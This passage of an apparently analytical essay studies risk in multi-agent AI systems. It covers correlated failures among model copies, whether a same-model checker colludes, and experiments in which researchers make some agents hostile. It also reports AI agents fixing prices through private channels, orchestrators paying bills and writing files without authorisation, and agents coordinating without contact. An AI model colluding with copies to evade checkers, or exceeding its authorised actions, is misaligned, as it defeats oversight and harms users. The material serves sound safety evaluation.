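| Harm requires | Independent | A tenth of the risk is shared | All together |
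|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile worker | 63% | 60% | 1% |
| Ten hostile workers | Less than 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Leaking a customer database might take one worker. A harm that needs many workers to act at once, such as disabling every backup, belongs in the second row, where nearly all the risk comes from a common cause.

Checkers reduce the first problem but don't remove it. If each of the 100 workers has its own checker, with the same 10% miss rate as before and the same 1% chance of being compromised, the risk under independence falls from 63% to about 10%. That is still ten times the risk if all copies are compromised together. With these numbers, assuming independence gives the higher calculated risk once there are ten or more worker-checker pairs.

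None of this contradicts the proof about full control. With no checker, harm is certain whether one worker is hostile or all of them are. The 63% and 1% figures differ only because the chance that at least one worker is hostile differs. Assuming full collusion is therefore cautious about checks failing together, but not about whether any instance is hostile. A developer who puts the chance of a scheming model at 1% and concludes that the risk is at most 1% has assumed that no worker goes wrong independently of the others.

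### Choosing a checker

The choice between a capable reviewer from the untrusted model and a weaker one from a different model depends on how likely the first is to collude. Suppose the worker is hostile. A checker running on the worker's own model catches 90% of its flaws unless it colludes, in which case it catches none. A weaker checker running on another model always catches 70%. If *c* is the chance of collusion, the same-model checker misses a share of

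*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9*c*,

while the other checker misses 0.3. The same-model checker is better if 0.1 + 0.9*c* is less than 0.3, which means that *c* must be below 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a different model improves safety above that point and reduces it below, as long as the different model really is this much weaker.

It is easy to use the wrong probability for *c*, which is the chance that the checker colludes *given that the worker is already hostile*. This chance can be very high even if hostility is rare. In the three-instance example, the worker is hostile only 1% of the time. Under independence, the checker is compromised in 1% of those cases, so the same-model checker is clearly better. If a tenth of the risk is shared, *c* is about 11%, and the same-model checker is still better, catching 80% of flaws compared with the other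 checker's 70%. If the instances always become hostile together, *c* is 100% and the same-model checker is useless. The other checker becomes the better choice when slightly more than a fifth of each instance's risk is shared.

So a developer who is even slightly worried about a hostile goal in the weights, and about nothing else, should choose the other model, but one who mostly fears malicious files should probably choose the more capable checker. Experiments and recorded incidents in which copies of a model had the chance to collude can help narrow down *c*.

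A developer could also use both checkers and accept code only when both approve it. With collusion, the pair misses 30% of flaws, the same as the weaker checker alone. Without collusion, it misses 3% if the checkers' mistakes are independent. If the weaker checker misses every flaw that the stronger one misses, the pair misses 10%, and adding the weaker checker helps only against collusion. The developer also pays for two reviews and probably has to deal with more false alarms.

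### Programs written separately

That calculation, like the claim that the other model "always" catches 70%, assumes that a checker with a different origin fails independently. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The cost kept it mostly within safety-critical work, but people have started experimenting with it again now that language models have made code cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

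*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs written by students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program they already trusted.

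Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such tests, based on Knight and Leveson's statistics. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

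About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and many of these shared faults came from parts of the problem that are easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not with the programs' limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways.

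In the experiment, two programs were still much better than one, even though they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. An average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. A second program would therefore have disagreed with the first on about 98% of the first one's failures.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, since they tested one application, the longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. They wrote that N-version programming might still reach the required reliability with more versions. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics misdescribed what Knight and Leveson did.

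### Models built by different companies

Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

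These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong. They don't measure how often that happens, so they can't go into the beta-factor formula. They do show that comparing two models' answers exposes fewer mistakes than a developer might expect, because the answers match when both models make the same mistake.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. On the first set of questions, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about two percentage points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted rate rose by about 13 points, to 74%. Two models from Google and Writer, with no relationship that the researchers knew of, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore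 weak evidence that they will have different blind spots, and the trend with accuracy suggests that the problem is worse among today's stronger models.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges to mark the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and it often overrated models from its own company the most. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If the weaker checker in the example behaved the same way, it would send back good code as well as miss bad code.

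Few measurements exist for working multi-agent systems, and they conflict. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* cites a three-agent triage system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if the agents erred independently. In that system, 57.2% of errors occurred while the agents agreed, so checking for disagreement would have missed more than half of them.

Tunctürk and colleagues found no sign of shared failure in a smaller test. Three agents, built on models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, read web pages and listed the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. If failures were independent, the two weaker agents should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, one agent's failures all came from a single chemical and the other's from three, out of seven on which they could have overlapped, so there was a 57% chance of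 seeing no overlap by luck. A common cause also doesn't always matter much. In their test, raising the shared fraction from zero to one only moved the upper estimate of the voting system's failure rate from 6.1% to 7.1%, because they had defined it as a fraction of the best agent's failures, which were rare, and the larger danger was the two weaker agents outvoting the best one.

All of this evidence concerns honest mistakes, so it doesn't weaken the main reason for using a different model, which is that a hostile goal in one model's weights isn't in the other's. But it does undermine the assumption that the other model's catch rate is fixed at 70%. A hostile worker would choose flaws that it expects a reviewer to miss, and if models miss the same flaws, it would often be right. If the other model caught only 60% of such a worker's flaws, the same-model checker would be the better choice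 up to a 33% chance of collusion instead of 22%.

### One worst-case figure or several

An evaluator could report a figure for each threat model or only the worst case, which for the coding system is a 100% chance of harm if the model is hostile.

The best argument for the single figure is that nobody can check the probabilities used to calculate the others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Checking independence is difficult even in the coding system. If the worker and the checker are compromised independently, both are compromised in one of every 10,000 tasks on average. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, evaluators would need about 30,000 tasks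 without a single case, and they would have to be sure of recognising a case if it occurred. A developer who assumes independence can report 0.22% when the true figure might be 1%.

The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. The National Academies say many people who assess environmental risks believe that wrongly declaring something safe is far worse than raising a false alarm. An evaluator who shares this view will accept a figure that is usually too high. But this argument supports the single figure only where it does not understate the risk. In the case of the hundred workers, multiplying that figure by the chance of a scheming model gives an answer 63 times too low.

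A worst-case figure can also lead to the more dangerous choice. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised American regulators for relying on such figures, and gave an example with two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. B is ten times as dangerous as A in the worst case, but its overall risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half that of A.

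The two checkers fit this pattern almost exactly. The same-model checker does worse in the worst case, but if the chance of collusion is 5%, it misses 14.5% of flaws, about half as many as the other checker.

A conspiracy of all the instances might do far more damage than one rogue worker, and the developer can account for this by assigning it a greater harm without raising its estimated probability. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued similarly about large accidents that even if a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, this is no reason to inflate the estimate of its probability.

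Giving several figures without probabilities wouldn't help much either. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that a wide range of estimates leaves policy makers to guess which one to believe, a scientific question they are badly placed to answer. They wanted scientists to state how likely each estimate is to be right. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) also favours giving decision makers the probability of harm under each option, so that they can decide what level is acceptable. Tunctürk and colleagues keep agent failures, voting-rule failures and the correlation between agents as separate terms, so that a reader can see which evidence would change the answer.

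For the coding system, with a tenth of each instance's risk shared, such a report could fit in a small table:

| Compromised instances | Probability | Chance of harm if so | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker only | 0.88% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Orchestrator only | 0.88% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Checker only | 0.88% | 0% | 0% |
| Any two | 0.02% | 70% on average | 0.02% |
| All three | 0.10% | 100% | 0.10% |

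The last column adds up to the 0.29% calculated earlier, apart from rounding. The bottom row still shows the worst case for readers who want to rely on it. The second column is a judgement that readers can replace with their own, and the third comes from control evaluations. For example, raising the chance of a hostile goal in the weights from 0.1% to 5% brings the total risk to about 5.2%. Almost all of that risk comes from the hostile goal, which a second checker running on the same model would do nothing to stop.

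## Experiments that corrupt only some of the agents

Several research groups have compromised selected agents in a team, left the others honest, and measured the resulting harm. Their results can't show how likely a worker or an orchestrator is to turn hostile, because the researchers chose which agents to compromise.

### Three hostile agents out of five

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares collusion with other kinds of misbehaviour in a team of one orchestrator and five debating agents. The orchestrator sends all five the same task. Each agent proposes an answer with its reasons and evidence, reads the other four proposals, and revises its own. The orchestrator then reads the revised answers and decides. The debating agents can search and read files, but only the orchestrator can change anything, for example by saving a file or sending a payment.

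The benchmark has 356 tasks: 200 questions with short answers, 56 office, travel and banking jobs, and 100 harmful requests. Combined with six families of attack, they make 3,958 test cases. The tests of collusion use 100 of the questions and mostly run on GPT-4o, an older model. In these tests, one, two or three of the debating agents had hostile instructions and the orchestrator was honest. The hostile agents followed one of three policies:

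- Collusion: they all argue for the same wrong answer.
- Independent errors: each picks its own wrong answer.
- Inconsistent messages: each tells different colleagues different things.

The researchers measured two kinds of damage. One is the share of questions the team got right without an attack and wrong with one. The other is the share of all questions on which the team read or changed something the task did not authorise.

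| Policy | Hostile agents | Correct answers changed | Unauthorised reads or writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 1 | 14.81% | 58% |
| Collusion | 2 | 16.98% | 60% |
| Collusion | 3 | 28.30% | 49% |
| Independent errors | 1 | 7.55% | 53% |
| Independent errors | 2 | 11.32% | 59% |
| Independent errors | 3 | 11.32% | 52% |
| Inconsistent messages | 3 | 5.66% | 74% |

With three hostile agents, collusion changed the most answers and produced the fewest unauthorised actions, while inconsistent messages did the opposite.

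Collusion changed answers by creating a majority and rarely persuaded honest agents. Under every policy, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. One question asked which film ranks first in an all-time box-office table. The three colluding agents all named *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents began with *Avatar*, the right answer, but then said the evidence was unclear, so the orchestrator went with the majority. When the hostile agents chose their answers independently, all three settled on *Titanic* after reading each other's messages, but the orchestrator judged the evidence for *Avatar* to be better. The orchestrator protected the team on most questions by weighing the evidence, whereas three colluding agents out of five would have won every simple majority vote.

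Unauthorised actions are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues think that conflicting proposals weaken the support for any single wrong answer but can easily introduce several unauthorised actions. Judging from their logs, the cause may be more mundane. In the box-office example, the honest orchestrator saved its analysis or its answer to a file, which was unauthorised because the task had asked only for an answer. It did this under independent errors and inconsistent messages but not under collusion. Perhaps it had more to write up when the reports contradicted each other than when a clear majority agreed, but one example can't establish that. The study also gives no overall rate for runs without an attack, so the orchestrator's ordinary behaviour may account for part of the 49% to 74%. That would fit with how little the rate depends on the number of hostile agents.

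Some differences in the table are also small in absolute terms. The percentages for changed answers are consistent with a total of about 53 questions, so with three hostile agents the policies changed about 15, 6 and 3 answers. The gap between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. For unauthorised actions, where all 100 questions count, the rates for collusion and independent errors are too close to tell apart, but 74% clearly differs from both.

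Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies also differed in their prompts and message formats, so coordination may not explain all of the gap between them. Even a single hostile agent, which had nobody to collude with, changed about twice as many answers under the collusion prompt as under the independent one.

If a red team told only to collude took that to mean agreeing on one wrong answer, it would report unauthorised actions on 49% of questions, although the same three agents could reach 74% by sending inconsistent messages. A single adversary controlling all three could also choose to send inconsistent messages, so the result is compatible with the proof that full control is the worst case. In the box-office example, the hostile agents coordinated their inconsistency, with all three naming *Avatar* to one honest agent and *Endgame* to the other.

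The goal mattered more than the policy. Three colluding agents told to cause an unauthorised read succeeded on 100% of questions, and on 96% when told to cause an unauthorised write. They changed very few answers in doing so. A red team therefore needs a specific goal and the freedom to choose how each of its agents behaves.

Newer models resisted collusion much better. With GPT-5 in every role, three colluding agents changed 6.9% of correct answers, and 12% of runs included an unauthorised action. With GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 3.28% and 7%. These tests covered only the collusion policy, so the policies can be compared only for GPT-4o.

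An attacker may not need hostile agents at all. In another test, all five agents were honest, but three of them searched a collection that contained fabricated documents. The team then got 60.38% of its previously correct answers wrong, about twice as many as with three colluding agents. An evaluator who counts only hostile instances would miss this danger, which also appeared in the earlier simulation of three reviewers who relied on the same faulty evidence.

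Debate can also spread a bad idea among honest agents. In one banking task, the user asked only for an address update, but a tampered file led the agents to read an unrelated bill. An agent working alone read the bill and did nothing about it. When five agents debated, two at first recommended paying it. After one round, all five recommended paying it, and the orchestrator sent the money.

### One risky subagent among four

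Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, compromised a smaller part of the system, a single subagent. In their tests, an orchestrator works with four subagents on a job such as freeing disk space. Three subagents serve the user, and the fourth has a private goal that puts the user at risk. Depending on the task, the fourth ignores dangers, pursues an attack built into the scenario, or tries to win authority over the work. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it has to decide which subagents to consult, whose advice to follow and which subagent gets to act.

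The orchestrator may also see a label for each subagent, which can be true or false. The label gives the subagent's model, its tier (top or cheaper), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers wrote 1,890 tasks and ran them on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, with one of three harnesses (the software that runs the agents). They obtained 27,826 valid runs.

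Even when another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator acted on the risky advice in 72% of cases on average, with rates for individual systems ranging from 48% to 100%. These cases are a small part of the data. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. More often, no subagent objected. No evidence against any response emerged in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

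The orchestrator often did not use good advice when it was available. Where one response recommended something dangerous, a safer response was present in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. Consulting all four subagents roughly halved how often the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice, from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of tasks where the risk spread further through the work fell by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%.

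A red team that played all four subagents could not discover this weakness, because the orchestrator would have no honest objection to ignore. The finding also affects the calculations for the coding system, which assume that a flaw causes no harm once an honest checker has caught it. If the orchestrator can overrule the checker, the developer needs to know how often an objection stops the change, and that could be much less than 90% of the time.

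The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The difference was smaller for final execution, which the risky response governed in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Even this difference may not come entirely from the labels, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the set of models behind the subagents changes along with the label.

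The source and timing of a correction mattered too. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24% of tasks after a correction from the same model family, and in 3.3% after one from another family. This supports Anderson's advice to use a monitor from a different family, though for a reason unrelated to collusion. The risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% when it came afterwards.

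The harm done by the end of a run was a poor guide to the orchestrator's judgement. Kimi-K2.6 had one of the lowest harm scores, 13.6 out of 100, yet it followed the risky subagent in every case where another subagent had contradicted it. Another AI model scored the runs, and in a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time on whether the risky subagent had kept its authority.

### Position and number

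*Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) most directly compares the effect of how many agents are compromised with the effect of which ones are. It uses two teams of four agents built from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the hierarchy, three analysers work on a question separately and a synthesiser combines their answers. In the chain, a solver drafts an answer, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector repairs them and a decider gives the final version.

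The researchers compromised an agent by replacing its model with an unaligned copy that lacked the original's safety behaviour. The copy kept the same role instructions and was not told to misbehave. The researchers then gave each team 159 harmful requests and counted the harmful final answers.

| Team | Compromised agents | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | None | 19.5% |
| Hierarchy | One analyser | 22.6% to 27.0% |
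| Hierarchy | Synthesiser | 52.8% |
| Hierarchy | All four | 73.0% |
| Chain | None | 17.6% |
| Chain | Solver | 42.8% |
| Chain | Verifier, corrector or decider | 18.9% to 20.8% |
| Chain | Verifier, corrector and decider | 40.9% |
| Chain | All four | 54.7% |

In the hierarchy, compromising the synthesiser alone added 33 percentage points, compared with 53 for compromising every agent. If exactly one agent were compromised, and each were equally likely to be the one, about two-thirds of the added harm would come from the synthesiser. In the chain, one compromised solver did about as much damage as the other three agents together. A threat model that specifies only that one of the four agents is compromised could therefore mean an increase of one percentage point or of 33.

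Writing the final answer doesn't always make a position dangerous, either. The decider writes it in the chain, much as the synthesiser does in the hierarchy, but compromising the decider added barely one point. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration only once and warn against interpreting the small differences, though the gap between the synthesiser and the analysers is too large to dismiss for that reason. A developer can't reliably identify the dangerous position from a diagram of the system, and would have to test each one.

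### A compromised orchestrator and a compromised subagent

The synthesiser only combines results, but an orchestrator usually assigns the work as well. Liu and colleagues tested a hostile orchestrator with five honest debating agents. It changed 100% of the correct answers and caused an unauthorised action in 100% of runs, whereas a single colluding debating agent had changed 14.81% of answers. The orchestrator's result follows almost directly from the system's design, because the orchestrator could ignore the debate and return its own wrong answer, and only it had the tools for changing files. Honest agents that only advise cannot prevent that, however many there are.

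Earlier work with older models found a smaller gap. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rewrote agents' instructions to make the agents introduce subtle mistakes. In a two-agent programming team, the coding score was 29.3 when the agent doing the work was faulty and 25.3 when the agent instructing it was. In a larger team modelled on a software company, the score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In both teams, the score was only four to five points lower when the faulty agent was the one in charge.

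The difference between these gaps probably reflects how much each role controls. The product manager writes requirements, but other agents write and test the code. The debate's orchestrator assigns the task, makes the decision and carries it out. In the coding system, compromising the orchestrator alone is as bad as compromising every agent if the orchestrator can add code to the website without the checker's approval or change the code after approval.

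An agent early in the process can also keep later checks from happening. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) attacked a pipeline of ten agents at several points. When they replaced worker agents, later reviewers filtered out some of the bad output, and accuracy fell less than under the other attacks. When they corrupted the planner's signals so that the task seemed finished, the pipeline stopped early and skipped agents that might have noticed the problem. The study's text and figures are inconsistent about which attack succeeded most often, so it is better evidence that an attack can prevent later checks than of which positions are most vulnerable.

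An orchestrator does more damage when compromised, but a subagent may be easier to compromise. Subagents often do the reading, so a malicious web page or file reaches them first. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Code ran with Opus 5 as the orchestrator and the weaker Haiku 4.5 as its subagents. The system accepted 20 of 180 forged facts, nearly as many as the 22 that Haiku 4.5 accepted alone. The system's error rate was 10.6 percentage points higher than Opus 5's alone. OpenAI's Codex showed a similar pattern, accepting 44 forged facts compared with 58 for its weaker model alone.

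In these tests, the strong, honest orchestrator corrected few of the weak subagent's mistakes. One likely reason is that it works from the subagent's reports and may never see the source. A worker that opens outside files can do less harm than the orchestrator, but if it is twenty times as likely to be compromised, it could easily be the larger risk.

### Hierarchies, chains and flat teams

Huang and colleagues also compared team structures, putting one faulty agent into each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams (where all agents talk to each other) and 23.7% in chains.

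The ranking shows how well a hierarchy copes with a bad subordinate. In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a debater or a problem-solver, and the judge or critic who gave the final answer stayed honest. The ranking seems to strongly support the researchers' recommendation of hierarchies, but it doesn't predict what happens under a bad orchestrator.

The ranking may not hold for other kinds of failure either. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), the agents worked correctly but messages between them went wrong. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, chains 3.3%, and hierarchies 3.2%.

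The two studies can be reconciled if having the same information from more than one source protects teams. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of their hierarchies to a senior agent that saw several versions of the same work and could notice when one was wrong. The flat teams in *When Messages Go Wrong* did better when a second route already carried the information that later agents needed, but lost much of that advantage when both routes depended on the same faulty source. The three-instance coding system has one worker and one set of instructions, so it lacks both kinds of protection even if it is called a hierarchy.

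Delegation can cause harm even when every agent is honest and only the user is hostile. Hagag and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, complied with 17% of harmful browsing requests alone and 36% when it worked under an orchestrator. With GPT-4o, splitting one agent's browsing tools between two specialists raises the share of harmful tasks completed from 10% to 38%. A specialist that gets one narrow instruction may not see enough of the request to recognise it as harmful.

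No arrangement is safest for every kind of task. With GPT-4o, an orchestrated team completes 31% of harmful browsing tasks, a chain 16%, and a group of equals 7%. On harmful programming tasks, the orchestrated team is safest at 17.5%, followed by the group of equals at 20.6% and the chain at 42.5%. The choice of model can matter more than the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completes at most 3% of the browsing tasks and none of the programming tasks in any arrangement.

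Because of these effects, a partly compromised team should be compared with the same team when all its members are honest. On a second set of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues found that a single Qwen3-8B model complied with 59.1%, while a hierarchy of four unmodified copies complied with 86.7%. An evaluator who compared a partly compromised team with a single honest agent would blame the compromised instance for harm that came from dividing up the work.

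### Choosing how strong the attacker is

A partial-compromise test has to specify more than the number and position of the hostile agents. In ORBIT, Hagag and colleagues let evaluators adjust four features of the attacker separately:

- Knowledge: whether the attacker knows nothing about the system's internals, knows the agents' roles and connections, or can also read every prompt and conversation.
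- Budget: how many agents the attacker may compromise, or how many attempts it gets.
- Persistence: whether the attack happens once or continues from turn to turn.
- Access: whether the attacker can reach the user's input, the results of tools, the agents' prompts, shared memory or files.

An evaluator can change one of these settings while keeping the attack constant, for example to measure how much a hostile worker gains from knowing the checker's instructions. The single-adversary assumption puts the settings near their maximum. Starting with one poorly informed worker and raising the settings one at a time would show which part of the assumption accounts for most of the estimated harm.

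Comparing different numbers of compromised agents works only if the attack stays the same. In ORBIT's tests on software projects with no safeguards, one compromised agent succeeded in 72% of runs and a colluding pair in only 30%. The pair had a different task, which succeeded only if both agents did their part, so this result does not contradict the proof about full control.

The earlier finding that defences did not carry over to collusion comes from these same tests. With a monitor in place, the lone agent's success rate fell to 12%, while the pair's stayed at 30%. A developer who prioritised threats using the results without safeguards would have focused on the lone agent, even though the pair was the larger threat once the monitor was in place. In a simulated project where agents divided up the work, however, colluding agents gained no measurable advantage, even without any defences.

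Hagag and colleagues call these tests only a partial control evaluation because the attacks are fixed in advance. They expect this makes fixed defences look more effective than they are. The same caution applies to the other experiments, which mostly measure how a system performs against particular attacks and provide little evidence about the worst a determined adversary could do.

### Agents that play the villain

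In most of these experiments, researchers make an agent hostile by writing hostile instructions into its prompt, and the agent may follow them badly. Huang and colleagues found that faulty agents sometimes lost track of the instruction to make mistakes and went back to correcting the work when other agents asked. More capable models carried out the faulty role better. Rewriting one agent's instructions lowered performance by 11.4 points in teams built on GPT-3.5 and by 18.2 points in teams built on GPT-4o.

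The encouraging results for newer models are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues changed the model in every role at once, so GPT-6 Astra played the three colluding agents as well as the honest ones. The low rate of changed answers could mean that the honest agents and the orchestrator had become harder to fool, or that the colluding agents made weaker arguments because their safety training discouraged deception. A model that had turned hostile by itself would not be held back in this way. Testing old and new models in each role separately would help to distinguish the two explanations.

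The unaligned copies that Chen and colleagues used avoid this problem because the model itself was changed, so the experiment doesn't depend on it agreeing to play a role. But such a copy has no goal of its own. It answers requests that the original would refuse, but it doesn't try to deceive the other agents or help another compromised copy. In the other experiments, the researchers gave the colluding agents their plan, so the agents didn't have to find each other or decide to cooperate. These tests therefore don't show whether copies would cooperate spontaneously.

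The tasks are also very different from those that worry developers most. They include trivia questions, short programming exercises and requests that a model ought to refuse, and most runs involve fewer than a dozen agents. A mistake has no consequences outside the test. In a company where hundreds of agents work for days on valuable code, there would be more chances to notice a hostile instance, but it could also do more damage. Neither effect is easy to estimate from these experiments, so a developer would have to repeat them on its own system. For a hierarchy with three or four roles, compromising each role in turn would add only three or four conditions to the test.

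## Experiments on whether copies of one model act together

Some experiments, unlike MADBench and ORBIT, put several copies of one model in the same situation with ordinary tasks and don't tell them whether to help each other. These results are more direct evidence about the single-adversary assumption.

Copies can look coordinated for quite different reasons. Suppose the worker in the coding system writes a security flaw and the checker passes it:

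| Pattern | Why the checker passes the flaw | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alike | It has the same blind spot as the worker | Copies make the same choices without any contact |
| Cooperating for gain | It gets something in return, such as finishing sooner | Copies help each other when helping pays |
| Sharing a hidden plan | Both want the flaw on the website, for a purpose nobody gave them | Copies pursue the same unassigned goal across different tasks and conceal it |

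The single-adversary assumption fully holds only if the copies share a hidden plan. An experiment that runs for a few hours with goals set by a prompt can show copies behaving alike or cooperating, but it is unlikely to reveal a plan that spans months.

### The same choice without contact

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of similar conduct from tests on groups of Claude agents. In one early test, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same moment to build a computer game together, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code store) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

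If 18 agents out of 30 choose the same name, two agents picked at random will match at least 35% of the time. That rate is very high for a name that could be almost anything. This suggests that two hostile copies might be able to agree on a password or a time to act without exchanging a message. Redwood Research was unsure whether copies could do this. The 30 agents weren't trying to match, but they had the same instructions and started at the same time. A worker and a checker have different instructions and see different text, so Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more.

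Acting alike can also hurt the copies themselves. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

The agents did something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players choose each round to cooperate or defect. A player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator, but everyone does badly if everyone defects. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. The more likely explanation is that each copy reached the same conclusion about when defecting would benefit it, because a group with a joint plan to earn rewards would have kept cooperating. To an observer, though, the simultaneous defections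 might look like a planned betrayal.

Even if the copies have no plan to act together, when one decides that its circumstances justify breaking a rule, others in the same circumstances will probably decide the same. When calculating risk, a developer should then treat those circumstances as a common cause and assign more of each instance's risk to the shared part.

Copies of one model can come to behave differently. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and told them to find security weaknesses in 15 software projects. Over a long run, the agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of weakness. In another group, which had to create something impressive, the agents could see what the others were doing, but over half still built either a ray tracer (a program that draws pictures by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

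### What copies fail to tell each other

A single adversary would also pool everything its instances know. Anthropic tested how well honest copies do this. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts held by individual agents showed that the other was better. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

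Guessing would have given 50%, so discussion usually led the weaker groups to the wrong answer. These agents had the same weights and goal and could talk openly, but still failed to share the important information or act on it. A hostile worker and checker would have the harder task of sharing information without being noticed. Mythos 5's score suggests that developers can't rely on this weakness for long.

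Older models were also bad at working together. When Anthropic had 80 agents build a game, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. A red team that assumes perfect teamwork therefore assumes more skill than most of these models showed.

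### Cooperation that pays

Copies cooperated much more readily when each stood to profit. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods in a pricing game, where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Such sellers normally have a reason to undercut each other. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

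The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of cooperation. Matching prices alone are weaker evidence, because honest competitors also match each other. The more important measure is how far prices are above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap using seller agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers could not send messages and had to respond to prices and sales.

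| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two copies, both told to value future profits | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both told the same | 21% |
| Two copies, one told to value only immediate profits | 10% |
| Two copies, one with less market data | 7% |
| One language model and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three copies | 36% |
| Four copies | 11% |
| Five copies | 3% |

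Replacing one of the copies with a smaller model made almost no difference, though the two sellers took longer to reach a stable price. Giving two copies different instructions more than halved the price increase, and giving them different data cut it by about two-thirds. In this game, an agent's context mattered more than whether it had the same weights as its partner. No pairing used two unrelated language models of similar ability, so these results can't show whether copies have any advantage over such a pair.

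Keppo and colleagues found no lasting collusion among five sellers, but Anthropic reported it in groups of up to eight. The private channel and the different models could both help explain the discrepancy.

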